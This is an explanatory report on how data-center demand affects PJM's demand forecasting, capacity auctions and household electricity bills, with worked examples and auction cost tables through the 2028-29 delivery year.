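# Data Centers, the PJM Power Grid and Rising Electricity Bills

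## What Reuters reported, and how the PJM grid works

PJM Interconnection runs the largest electric power grid in the United States. It serves about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, from Illinois to New Jersey. Its territory also has more data centers than any other grid's. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. On 9 July 2025, Reuters reported that these data centers were using power faster than companies could build new plants, and that electricity bills in some parts of PJM's territory would rise by more than 20% that summer.

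Reuters was referring to the summer of 2025. Some later copies of the article carry 2026 dates, but Renigunta (2025), in *US electricity bills to surge amid PJM grid strain*, published the day after the original, gave the season as summer 2025. The 20% figure was a projection for only some areas, and Reuters named neither the areas nor the forecaster. The subheading of Engadget's *Major US power operator says AI and data center demands are pushing* applied the figure to all of PJM's territory, though the article itself limited it to "some parts".

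PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and, separately, for capacity, a commitment to be available when the grid is under the most stress. It buys most of this capacity at auction. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt kept available for one day), an increase of more than 800%, according to R Street Institute's *Everything You Wanted to Know About PJM's Capacity Auction*. The new price took effect on 1 June 2025, so that summer's bills were the first that could reflect it.

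PJM told Reuters that the causes were largely outside its control. It blamed state energy policies that had closed fossil-fuel plants too early, and the growth of data centers in Northern Virginia and elsewhere. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, said that PJM had cleared about 46 gigawatts of new power projects in recent years, but that developers were not building them because of local opposition, supply chain delays and trouble with financing.

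More than a dozen developers, regulators, lawyers and other experts told Reuters that PJM had made matters worse. Its auctions had run late while regulators considered rule changes, and in 2022 it had stopped processing new applications to connect power plants because it was overloaded with more than 2,000 requests. PJM denies that this queue led to the shortage. The 46 gigawatts support its position, since they show that permission to connect is not the only obstacle. But they don't show whether developers might have finished more plants by 2025 if the queue had moved faster.

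The argument was still going a year later. In February 2026, PJM's interim chief executive, Mills (2026), thanked the governor of Illinois and the former governor of New Jersey for acknowledging that supply and demand were behind the high costs. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Data Center-Driven Power Price Spike Threatens Top Grid Operator* (2026) reported that regulators, state officials and utility executives were complaining that PJM approved new plants too slowly, and that federal officials had suggested breaking it up. How much blame PJM deserves depends on which of these factors it can change.

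### What PJM can and cannot do

PJM directs the flow of power across its member utilities' lines. The utilities keep ownership of the lines but give PJM operational control, and PJM itself owns no lines or generators. *What is PJM and what does it do?*, a public guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compares the job to air traffic control. PJM began as a pool through which utilities shared power, and its initials come from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. In 2002 it became the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization, a non-profit that runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for a region.

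The electricity entering a grid has to equal the electricity leaving it at every moment. PJM keeps the two in balance mostly by running markets. Each day, plant owners offer power for each hour of the next day, and PJM's software picks the cheapest combination that the lines can carry. If a line into a city is full, PJM may have to run a more expensive plant inside the city while a cheaper one farther away sits idle. On the day, a second market covers departures from the plan, such as a plant breaking down or an afternoon being hotter than forecast. Its prices change every five minutes.

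PJM also plans the high-voltage network up to 15 years ahead. It identifies where lines will overload, invites companies to propose solutions, and recommends the best ones to its board. The chosen companies seek state and local approval for the routes, then build and own the lines. In February 2026, the board approved a package that will cost about $11.8 billion, according to PJM's *FAQ* (2026). The *FAQ* lists data center demand in Northern Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania among the reasons for the package.

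PJM has much less say over power plants. It studies whether a proposed plant can connect safely, but it can't order anyone to build one. It also can't turn a data center away. New customers of any size apply to the local utility, which generally must serve everyone in its area. PJM likens a data center to a new house, whose owner expects electric service to be available. PJM still has to plan for this demand, and its main way to get plants built is to pay for capacity and hope the price persuades companies to build them.

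### Energy, capacity and the peak

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a plant is producing electricity, or how fast a customer is using it, at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the total produced or used over a period. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, explains that a 1 MW generator running at full output for an hour produces 1 MWh, while one running at half output produces 0.5 MWh. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is a thousandth of a megawatt-hour. PJM estimates that one megawatt is enough for about 800 homes.

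In these markets, energy means the electricity people consume, measured in megawatt-hours, and capacity means the ability to produce it, measured in megawatts. A grid can badly need a plant's capacity even if it rarely uses the plant's energy. In New England in 2017, coal- and oil-fired plants made up about 26% of the system's capacity but produced only 3% of its energy, according to *Capacity vs. Energy*, a primer from the grid operator ISO New England. The owner of a plant that runs so little will struggle to recover its fixed costs from energy sales, and capacity payments exist to cover them.

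A grid needs enough capacity for its hour of highest demand, when demand is far above average. PJM's average load from January to early July 2026 was 94,068 MW, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Between 5 and 6 p.m. on 2 July 2026, during a heat wave, demand reached an estimated 168,158 MW, nearly 80% more. Micek (2026), reporting for S&P Global, noted that this broke the record of 165,563 MW set in August 2006. The new figure is preliminary and includes about 6,100 MW that customers did not use because PJM had paid them in advance to cut their consumption in an emergency. PJM added these reductions back in to show what it would otherwise have had to supply. In the summer of 2025, which Reuters wrote about, demand peaked at about 161,297 MW on 23 June, by PJM's preliminary count.

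Networks have to be large enough for the highest expected load, as CAPS (2024), the association of consumer advocates in the PJM states, explains in its transmission handbook. Spare generating capacity on a mild April night can't help meet demand on a July afternoon. Networks also need a margin above the expected peak because plants fail, often in the same weather that drives up demand. In the winter of 2017–18, New England had more than 32,000 MW of capacity for a forecast peak of 21,197 MW, but it still came close to running short when a two-week cold snap forced some generators to shut down or produce less. PJM therefore credits a plant only with what it expects the plant to deliver at times of highest risk, which it calls accredited capacity.

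A data center increases both the energy the grid must supply and the capacity it needs. One that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day and adds 100 MW to peak demand, whenever the peak occurs. Air conditioners that together draw 100 MW on only the ten hottest afternoons of the year add just as much to the peak but use a tiny fraction of the energy. If the data center could switch off or run on its own generators on those afternoons, the grid would need almost no extra capacity for it, and it could still use nearly as much energy.

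PJM's load shows signs of this steady demand. In October 2026 Souder (2026), PJM's head of system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that most of the rapidly growing demand came from data centers and other very large customers. Partly as a result, owners could no longer depend on a lull in spring and autumn to shut plants for maintenance. Monitoring Analytics found that average load in the first half of 2026 grew by 3.4% in off-peak hours and by 2.3% in peak hours. One would expect faster off-peak growth from customers who run all night, though the weather may have contributed.

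### Who decides what

PJM's authority comes from FERC, which regulates wholesale electricity sales, meaning sales from a generator to a company that will resell the power. PJM writes the market rules, and FERC must approve them. A board of ten managers has the final say over most of what PJM submits to FERC. Nine of the managers are elected, and the tenth is PJM's chief executive.

PJM's members vote on rule changes before the board considers them. The members are divided into five sectors, which are power plant owners, other suppliers, transmission line owners, local distributors and large consumers. Each sector holds 20% of the vote, regardless of how many companies belong to it. A proposal needs two-thirds of the vote in each of the two senior committees, so any two sectors voting together can block a change, but one sector alone cannot.

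The members can bypass the board with a two-thirds vote and file a change with FERC themselves under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. Anyone can also bypass it by complaining to FERC, under section 206, that an existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. Reuters reported that consumer advocates for several states, including Maryland and New Jersey, complained this way after the 2024 price jump and asked for a new auction.

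State utility commissions have no vote at PJM. They coordinate their positions through the Organization of PJM States and advise PJM. The states' consumer advocates do vote, one office per state, in the group for end-use customers. A commission's main power is setting the retail rates of privately owned utilities. It examines what those utilities spend on poles and wires but has no authority over the wholesale price of capacity. City governments set the rates of municipal utilities, and elected boards set those of rural cooperatives.

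Governors have no formal role either, but they have influenced PJM informally. PJM agreed to the temporary cap on capacity prices with Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had threatened to pull the state out of the grid. It first applied the cap in the July 2025 auction.

Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm, is PJM's market monitor. According to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), it looks for companies that manipulate prices or have the power to raise them, and for flaws in the market's rules. It can recommend changes but not impose them. Its calculations are important to the dispute over data centers because it has the market's detailed records and sells no power.

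People disagree about whether this arrangement can cope with the present shortage. FERC held a conference in July 2026 on reforming how PJM governs itself. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors markets, argued afterwards that PJM's board, members and states should write the reforms instead of having FERC impose them.

### What a household pays for

Most of a household's electricity bill goes on four things. Energy is the power itself, and capacity is the commitment to have enough of it at the peak. Transmission covers the high-voltage lines between regions, and distribution the local poles and wires that bring power to the house. The first three are wholesale costs under FERC's oversight. Distribution is a local cost, which states generally regulate, and it does not appear in the market monitor's figures for wholesale power:

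| Wholesale cost in PJM, January–June | 2025, $ per MWh | 2026, $ per MWh | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 | 63.5% |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 | 17.1% |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 | 17.4% |
| Other services and administration | 1.73 | 2.32 | 2.0% |
| Total | 76.16 | 114.50 | 100% |

The total for 2026 is about 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding distribution, taxes and the supplier's own costs. The cost of capacity tripled in a year, though energy costs rose by more in dollar terms. The shares also vary by month. Capacity was only 8.3% of the total in January 2026, when energy prices soared during a winter storm, and 22.8% by June. The higher capacity prices appear in Monitoring Analytics' monthly figures from June 2025, when capacity began to cost more than transmission for the first time since 2019.

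Households buy their electricity from a retail supplier, not from PJM. The supplier, which may be the local utility or a competing company, buys wholesale power and resells it. How directly a change in the wholesale price affects customers' bills depends on the state. Until the 1990s nearly every utility was vertically integrated, meaning it owned the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires. Utilities in Virginia, West Virginia and Kentucky still largely work this way. In these states, the state commission sets a rate that covers the cost of the utility's plants, and if those plants earn more in PJM's markets, the extra income can offset much of what the utility pays for its customers' power.

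Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio and several other states separated power generation from local delivery. In these states, the local utility owns the wires, other companies own the power plants, and suppliers buy electricity from the market, either directly or through another buyer. When the price of capacity rises, suppliers have no plants of their own whose extra revenue would offset the cost, so they pass it on to customers.

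Some utilities also stay out of the capacity auction by showing PJM that they have enough capacity of their own, an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement. For the 12 months from June 2026, these utilities supplied about 11,900 MW themselves, while PJM bought about 134,400 MW at auction for everyone else.

A data center can therefore raise the bill of a household hundreds of miles away, even if the household's own usage doesn't change. The local utility tells PJM how much power it expects its new customers to need, and PJM adds this to its forecast of peak demand, often before the data center has been built. PJM then works out the reliability requirement, which is the accredited capacity needed to keep expected shortages to no more than one day in ten years. If the requirement has grown faster than the supply of plants, the auction price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, including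 capacity from plants that have been running for decades. PJM charges the cost to retail suppliers, who recover it from their customers over the following year or more.

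## How data centers enter PJM's demand forecast

Each January, PJM publishes a forecast of demand for the next 20 years, which it uses to decide how much capacity to buy and where the high-voltage network needs new lines. Most of the forecast comes from statistical models of how the weather, the economy and household appliances affect electricity use. These models can't predict where a technology company will put its next data center, so PJM asks the local utilities how much data center demand they expect, scales down their answers and adds the result to the forecast.

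### The base model

For its January 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) used data from 2015 to 2024 to fit separate models for homes, businesses and industry. The inputs included an economic forecast from Moody's Analytics, federal data on appliances, and S&P Global's projections for electric vehicles and customers' own solar panels and batteries. PJM then ran 403 scenarios based on weather from 1994 to 2024. The main figure is peak demand in typical weather, so a heat wave can push demand well above it.

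This approach suits demand that grows gradually with the population and the economy. The utility AEP told PJM in its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) that data centers had made growth more concentrated, less connected to the economy and harder to predict with traditional methods. A single customer can now affect the forecast. ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, testified that the average large load seeking a connection over the previous 12 months was 700 MW, as much as a small city uses. The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state consumer offices and other ratepayer representatives, cited this testimony in a filing to FERC.

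PJM also has to avoid counting data centers twice. Its historical data include the ones already running, so a model fitted to that data will project some of their growth. PJM (2026) illustrated the problem in February with a made-up example, in which data center load grows from 10 units in 2021 to 150 in 2025. A straight line through those years reaches 315 by 2030, but the example's forecast for data centers is 550. Adding 550 to the trend would count 315 of those units twice. PJM therefore removes data centers from the history before fitting the model, then adds the full data center forecast, which is 550 in the example. It separately publishes the growth beyond the past trend, which is 235 in the example.

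Factories raise the same problem, because the economic forecast already allows for industrial growth. For this reason, PJM left out a manufacturing request from Duke and an electric vehicle battery plant in ComEd's territory in its review for the 2026 forecast, according to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025).

### From a utility's request to the auction

PJM has no queue for new customers like the one for power plants, so each July it asks utilities to report the large loads they expect. The utilities submit their figures and present them to a PJM subcommittee in September, and PJM spends the autumn deciding how much to accept. One FirstEnergy request, included in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's case files, covered 34 data centers, seven industrial projects and a stadium across six states.

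PJM adds what it accepts to the base model's output to get a peak for each future year. In the January 2026 forecast, the 2028 peak was for the main capacity auction, and the 2031 peak was for planning transmission lines. The 2026 peak was for a smaller, final auction in which PJM could adjust the capacity it had already bought for that year.

PJM buys capacity in advance because power plants take years to build. If it waited until data centers were running, the auction price couldn't attract new plants in time. Customers start paying when the delivery year begins, after the main auction has set the price. If a data center in the forecast has opened by then, its electricity supplier pays a share of the cost. If it hasn't, PJM still has to pay the plants, and it recovers the money from existing customers.

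If the forecast is too high, the unneeded capacity may be the smaller part of the cost, because a higher forecast can also raise the price of all the other capacity. At the 2025–26 price of $269.92 per megawatt-day, an extra 1,000 MW costs about $99 million a year. On the roughly 134,400 MW that PJM bought at auction for 2026–27, every extra $10 per megawatt-day costs about $490 million. Behr (2025) reported in *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had warned that residents would bear these higher costs even if the data centers never got built. He also cited the market monitor's estimate that existing and forecast data centers had added $7.2 billion to the July 2025 auction.

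### Why requests exceed what gets built

A developer that needs one site may apply for power at several, often in different states, and build where it gets the best offer. Even if each utility reports its own application honestly, the total will be several times too high. Some applicants don't intend to build. They buy land, apply for a connection, and hope to sell the site to a technology company at a higher price. A column in RTO Insider, a trade publication, compared this to how power plant developers behaved before FERC made them put more money at risk to stay in the queue.

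Large-load requests to ComEd rose from 80 MW in 2019 to 652 MW in 2022, 3,931 MW in 2024 and 8,272 MW in 2025. Much of this growth may reflect real demand, since companies greatly increased their spending on AI over the same period. But applying costs much less than building a data center, so some of the growth may come from applications for data centers that will never be built. The request totals don't show how much comes from each.

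Even a data center that opens on schedule will use less power than its owner requested. Owners ask for enough to run everything at once, with room to expand, and they install computers over several years. PJM normally assumes that a data center will eventually use 70% of the capacity requested and will take at least three years to reach that level. Exelon, which owns ComEd and the utilities serving Baltimore, Philadelphia and Washington, allowed five or eight years in the figures it submitted for the 2026 forecast.

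The industry as a whole can also build only so much, because data centers compete for the same chips, electrical equipment, construction workers and money. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential customers, added up the utilities' preliminary requests for the 2026 forecast and got 32 GW of new data centers by 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, these would cost roughly $1 trillion, far more than companies were spending on data centers nationwide. The total was also about as large as some national forecasts for the next five years.

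This was a strong argument against accepting the requests as submitted, and PJM didn't. PJM (2025) replied to the Maryland office in December that its new rules had produced a much lower forecast than the utilities' figures. It had also cut requests in earlier years. For the 2025 forecast, it provisionally accepted about 17,100 MW more large load in 2030 than its previous forecast had included and rejected another 14,400 MW, according to PJM's *Preliminary Load Adjustment Requests Summary* (2024).

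### How PJM screens the requests

PJM has long asked in its guidelines for evidence that a project is real. The evidence listed by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) includes a press release or regulatory case that made the project public, a signed agreement between the customer and the utility, and the inclusion of the new load in the utility's own financial plans. PJM also asks for any independent analysis the utility has. The financial plans are a useful check because a utility that tells PJM to expect a data center should be telling its investors the same thing.

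For the 2026 forecast, PJM gave signed agreements much more weight. It classed a project as "firm" if the customer had a contract for electric service or a construction commitment, and only firm projects could affect the capacity auction. It classed projects with weaker documents, such as a letter of agreement or a feasibility study, as "non-firm". For most utilities, PJM counted none of the demand from non-firm projects before 2030 and half of it afterwards. It then usually reduced that amount further to fit national projections of data center growth, having estimated that its territory had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025.

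Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 MW. PJM assumes the data center will eventually use 700 MW. If the project is firm and its load grows evenly over three years, PJM counts about 233 MW after the first year, 467 MW after the second and 700 MW after the third. If the project is non-firm, PJM counts nothing until 2030 and then at most 350 MW.

The evidence that demand is "firm" varies by utility. Exelon's utilities had a construction commitment and a financial deposit for every project they submitted. FirstEnergy's projects qualified if they had a contract or were already under construction. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, uses its own model of data center growth. PJM treated Dominion's whole forecast as firm because it was no higher than the demand Dominion's customers had signed for.

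Requiring a financial commitment from data centers can sharply reduce a utility's demand forecast, but may not be enough to make it accurate. After AEP Ohio introduced a special tariff for data centers, its large-load forecast fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Manufacturers argued that the new figure was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. They objected that the utility was using the tariff's 85% minimum demand charge to justify its forecast. A customer that agrees to pay for 85% of its capacity won't necessarily use that much. PJM had nonetheless accepted a utilization rate above 70% for AEP's data centers because the company supplied historical data to support it.

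PJM tightened the process again for the 2027 forecast. In changes to *Manual 19* (2026), it asks utilities to identify each facility's owner and location, report whether the developer controls the site, and separate existing load from planned load. Utilities must also give their state regulators a chance to comment, and ask customers whether they have applied for the same project elsewhere. This last requirement depends heavily on customers' honesty. When PJM was considering it in September 2025, its executive vice president, Stu Bresler, called the approach "thou shalt ask" and admitted that PJM might not be able to enforce it.

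For the first time, PJM has also hired a consulting firm to make an independent forecast of data center demand. According to Charles River Associates' *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (2026), the firm is working with Omdia and CRU, which research the technology and metals industries. The forecast will cover AI adoption and possible shortages of power and materials. An outside forecast can catch errors that contract checks would miss. For example, every utility may have signed agreements with its developers, but those developers may all be counting on the same limited supply of equipment.

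### The forecasts and the load so far

In July 2025, Reuters reported that PJM expected demand to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, all but 2 GW of it from data centers. In November 2025, after reviewing the requests for its next forecast, PJM still thought data center demand could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030.

The January 2026 forecast was lower in the near term and higher in the long term. PJM cut its expected summer peak by 2,564 MW for 2026 and by 4,414 MW for 2028, but raised its ten-year growth rate from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. It expected a peak of 222,106 MW in 2036, 65,733 MW more than in 2026. Stricter screening of data centers was only one reason for the near-term cuts. According to the American Public Power Association, large loads accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% reduction for 2026, a weaker economic outlook for 0.5 points, and electric vehicles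 for 0.1. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the cuts reflected delays to data centers, not weaker demand for them.

PJM's board wrote on 27 July that new large loads would increase demand by about 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (Kasznica, Cooper and Landau, 2026). This is larger than the 65.7 GW in the January forecast, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the January forecast covers all types of customers and ends two years earlier. The board's estimate reached wider attention in August, when *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported on the plan PJM had just filed.

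This growth would be much faster than any in PJM's recent history. The record peak of July 2026 was only about 2,600 MW above the previous record, set 20 years earlier, and PJM now expects 25 times that increase in 10 years. The July 2026 peak was nearly 12,000 MW above the 156,373 MW that PJM had forecast for the year. That forecast assumed typical weather, and the record came during a heat wave, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was too low.

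Data centers' own load is a better test of the forecast, but PJM's records of it are incomplete. PJM's *2026 Load Forecast Accuracy Report* compares past forecasts with data center demand only where utilities have provided the historical figures. About 11,000 MW of data center load was on PJM's grid by 15 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026). A year earlier, the market monitor had estimated that existing and planned data centers would add nearly 12,000 MW to the 2026 summer peak. The two figures may count different things, since data centers don't always use all the power available to them, but they are close enough to suggest that the 2026 forecast wasn't greatly inflated.

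PJM's forecast for the later years is much harder to support with meter data, and it depends on plans that companies can still change. Growth of 30 GW between 2025 and 2030 would be nearly three times the load connected by October 2026, and growth of 70 GW would be more than six times that load.

### The reductions of autumn 2026

Twelve utilities, including Dominion, AEP, Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL, presented new large-load figures to PJM on 29 September 2026, PJM Inside Lines reported in *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). By early November, the utilities' forecasts had fallen enough to affect PJM's plan for an emergency purchase of capacity. Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.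 That drop is only a rough guide to how far the forecasts fell, because the purchase is meant to fill a gap between demand and supply, and a modest cut in demand can close most of that gap.

Exelon had already cut the data center load it considered highly probable by 40% in July, to 11 GW, which implies an earlier figure of about 18 GW. Its chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, said the company had used transmission service agreements to weed out speculative projects (Howland, 2026, *Exelon 'high probability' data center load falls 40%*). Like AEP Ohio's earlier reduction, this came after the utility asked developers for a stronger commitment. If most of the 7 GW that dropped out had been solid projects, more of the developers would probably have signed agreements.

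Utilities may also have had a reason to submit low figures. Before the reductions, Jefferies predicted that utilities would be cautious because their residential customers could end up paying if PJM bought too much capacity in the emergency purchase, according to Developments Today's *PJM's Latest Proposal Shows How Quickly Large-Load Growth Is Rewriting Power Planning*. A lower forecast could therefore reflect either fewer real projects or a utility's reluctance to accept the cost of uncertain ones. The Exelon and AEP Ohio cuts fit the first explanation better, since both followed new commitments from customers. PJM's decision on the 2026 requests will appear in its next forecast, planned for January 2027.

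### Too high or too low?

Critics of the forecast can point out that utilities have consistently asked PJM to include far more demand than it would accept, and that the utilities' own estimates have shrunk when they required developers to sign contracts. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

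PJM answers that the growth is already visible and that supply isn't keeping up. At a FERC conference in October 2026, Christopher Pilong, who directs PJM's operations planning, compared data center demand to a rising sea level because it affects every hour of the day. PJM had to use emergency procedures that month when hot weather arrived while many plants were closed for maintenance. Pilong said this wouldn't have happened two or three years earlier, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). His remarks are good evidence that data centers have changed how the grid operates, but they provide little evidence about whether PJM's demand forecast for 2030 is right.

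The argument for erring on the high side is that forecasting too much demand makes customers overpay, perhaps by billions of dollars, while forecasting too little may leave the grid short of power, and nobody can build a plant quickly enough to fix that. A study for Pennsylvania's utility commission modeled a worst case in which shortages would occur on more than 13 days a year, compared with PJM's standard of one day in ten years. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reported that this could begin by 2030.

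However, a high forecast protects customers only if it leads to more supply. If companies can't build plants in time, it raises the price without preventing the shortage. The worst case also assumes that data centers keep connecting when there isn't enough power for them, which PJM and the states could try to prevent.

The two sides also disagree about different years. PJM's rules now keep most projects without signed contracts out of the auction, so the next few auctions depend mainly on whether data centers with contracts open on time and use as much power as PJM assumes. Unsigned projects matter more to forecasts for the 2030s, when PJM has to decide on transmission lines that customers will pay for over decades.

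## How the capacity auction sets a price

The capacity auction uses PJM's demand forecast to set a price. PJM decides in advance how much it will pay for different amounts of capacity and compares those prices with what power plants ask for. Every seller then gets the same price, unless the lines into an area can't carry enough power from elsewhere. In the July 2026 auction, for example, PJM bought capacity for the 2028–29 delivery year, which runs from 1 June 2028 to 31 May 2029.

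### How much capacity PJM needs

PJM first calculates its reliability requirement, the accredited capacity it needs for the year:

Reliability requirement = forecast peak demand × forecast pool requirement

The forecast pool requirement is a ratio that combines two numbers. One is the reserve margin PJM needs, which was 20% for 2028–29. The other is the average accreditation of its plants, as a share of their maximum output. This was about 78%, and 1.20 × 0.78 is roughly 0.94. Using the exact figures in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the calculation is:

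165,953.5 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW

The 156,013 MW that PJM needs is less than its peak demand because it is accredited capacity. Providing it takes plants with a combined maximum output of about 199,000 MW, which is 20% more than the peak.

The requirement can also grow faster than demand. It rose 3,613 MW from the year before, while the forecast peak rose only 1,375 MW. Nearly two-thirds of the requirement's increase came from higher average accreditation, which didn't make the shortage worse because the same plants also counted for more as supply.

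Utilities that provide their own capacity committed 10,864 MW for 2028–29, which left PJM about 145,150 MW to buy at auction.

### Offers and the clearing price

Plant owners offer their capacity at a price per megawatt-day. Large customers can also sell capacity by promising to cut their consumption in an emergency, which PJM calls demand response. Owners of existing plants generally have to take part, so that a company can't hold back one plant to raise the price for its others. PJM also checks whether it could meet its capacity requirement without its three largest suppliers. It couldn't in any of the four auctions from July 2024 to July 2026, so it limited the prices at which owners could offer existing plants.

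PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Suppose it needs 100 MW and has offers of 60 MW at $0, 40 MW at $50 and another 40 MW at $200. It accepts the first two and pays both $50 per MW per day, for a total of $5,000 a day. If it needs 101 MW, it has to accept part of the third offer, and the price for everyone becomes $200. The 1% increase in capacity roughly quadruples the total, to $20,200 a day.

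An owner may be willing to accept very little because the plant will run anyway, but the owner still gets the full clearing price. When there is a surplus of capacity, the clearing price is low, which should encourage the least profitable plants to close.

PJM draws a demand curve that gives the price it will pay for each amount of capacity, so it may buy more or less than its requirement depending on the price. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2024) explained in a complaint to FERC that, for delivery years up to 2025–26, the curve stayed at its maximum price until PJM had 99% of its requirement, then fell as the amount of capacity rose.

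PJM bases the height of the demand curve on the cost of a new gas plant. It estimates the yearly cost of building and running one, then subtracts what the plant would earn from selling energy. The result, called the net cost of new entry, is the capacity payment an investor would need to break even. In an ordinary market, buyers' choices determine the demand curve, but here PJM calculates it using a method that FERC approves. A different estimate or formula can therefore change the price even if no plant or customer has changed.

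### Why a small shortage is so expensive

In the auction for 2024–25, sellers offered about 8,500 MW more generation and demand response than PJM bought, and the price was $28.92. In the next auction, for 2025–26, only 21 MW of year-round capacity went unsold and the price rose to $269.92, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024).

When there is a surplus, sellers have to compete, and the price stays close to the last offer PJM accepts. Once PJM has bought almost everything available, a higher price can't bring in more capacity before the auction ends, so the demand curve sets the price for the capacity PJM has. Because the curve is steep, a slightly smaller supply can raise the price sharply.

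S&P Global (2024) reported two estimates of how much a little more supply would have lowered the 2025–26 price. Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm working for Maryland's consumer advocate, found that including the state's Brandon Shores and Wagner power plants in the auction would have lowered the price from $269.92 to $163.46. PJM had asked the plants' owner to keep them open to support the local grid, but they weren't in the auction. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that 7 GW of new plants could have lowered the price to as little as $98.

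Both estimates came from groups campaigning for lower prices, and they depend on assumptions about what other sellers would have done. But they are consistent with a steep demand curve. The two Maryland plants had at most 2,100 MW of capacity between them, less than 2% of what PJM bought, and Synapse's estimated price was 39% lower than the actual one. On those figures, each missing 100 MW raised the price by about $5 per megawatt-day. That increase added roughly $250 million a year to the cost of all the capacity PJM bought, while the 100 MW itself would have cost about $10 million. PJM has since started entering some plants of this kind in the auction at a price of $0 and crediting the revenue to customers.

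Extra demand has much the same effect as missing supply, because a higher forecast moves the whole demand curve toward larger quantities.

A steep curve gives PJM more control over how much capacity it buys, but makes prices less stable than a flatter curve would. When PJM reviewed the curve in 2022, it had been buying more capacity than it needed for years, so it proposed a steeper curve from 2026–27. Pennsylvania argued that the change made no sense once the surplus had gone. With the new curve, a few extra megawatts could make the price collapse, and a shortfall of a few megawatts could send it to the maximum, even though the grid would be in nearly the same condition.

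Even specialists found the result hard to predict. Before the July 2025 auction, analysts at Mizuho Securities first expected the price to reach its upper limit of about $325. After studying the rules again, they thought it could land anywhere between that and the lower limit of about $175, according to S&P Global (2025).

### Higher prices in constrained zones

PJM can't always use a plant in Illinois to meet a shortage in Baltimore. Before each auction, it estimates how much capacity each part of its territory needs and how much transmission lines could bring in during an emergency. It draws separate demand curves for the areas where imports might be too limited. If an area reaches its import limit and still needs more capacity, PJM accepts more expensive offers from inside the area, and the price there rises above the price elsewhere.

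This happened in two zones for 2025–26, where the price was $466.35 in Baltimore Gas and Electric's zone and $444.26 in Dominion's. At the general price of $269.92, all of that year's capacity would have cost about $13.4 billion. The higher prices in the two zones added $1.3 billion, almost all of it in Dominion's, bringing the total to $14.7 billion.

Suppliers in a constrained zone pay the higher local price for all their capacity, including what comes from cheaper areas, but PJM credits them for the price difference on the imports.

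### The results since 2024–25

In July 2026, the price was $325 per megawatt-day throughout PJM's territory. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the total cost as $16.4 billion, which anyone can check:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

Together with the 10,864 MW from utilities outside the auction, PJM had 149,182 MW. This was 6,831 MW less than its requirement.

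| Delivery year | Price, $ per MW-day | Capacity bought, MW | Reserve margin | Target margin | Total cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 28.92 | 147,479 | 20.4% | 14.7% | 2.2 |
| 2025–26 | 269.92 | 135,684 | 18.5% | 17.8% | 14.7 |
| 2026–27 | 329.17 | 134,205 | 18.9% | 19.1% | 16.1 |
| 2027–28 | 333.44 | 134,478 | 14.9% | 20.0% | 16.4 |
| 2028–29 | 325.00 | 138,318 | 14.7% | 20.0% | 16.4 |

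The prices are for most of PJM's territory and exclude the higher prices in constrained zones. The reserve margins also cover utilities that provide their own capacity. The total costs are larger than what customers pay at these prices, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

The capacity bought for 2024–25 isn't comparable with the later amounts because PJM changed how it accredits plants the following year, and Dominion, which had been providing its own capacity, joined the auction. Comparing prices is more meaningful because they show what a supplier without its own plants had to pay for each megawatt.

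For 2026–27, PJM got 139 MW more than it needed, a margin of about 0.1%. The next auction, in December 2025, was the first in which its whole territory fell short. PJM put the shortfall at 6,623 MW and later revised it to 6,516 MW. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand to data centers.

The shortfall slightly reduced the total cost, because PJM pays only for the capacity it gets. Buying the missing 6,831 MW in July 2026 at the same price would have added about $0.8 billion.

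### The 2025–26 change in accreditation

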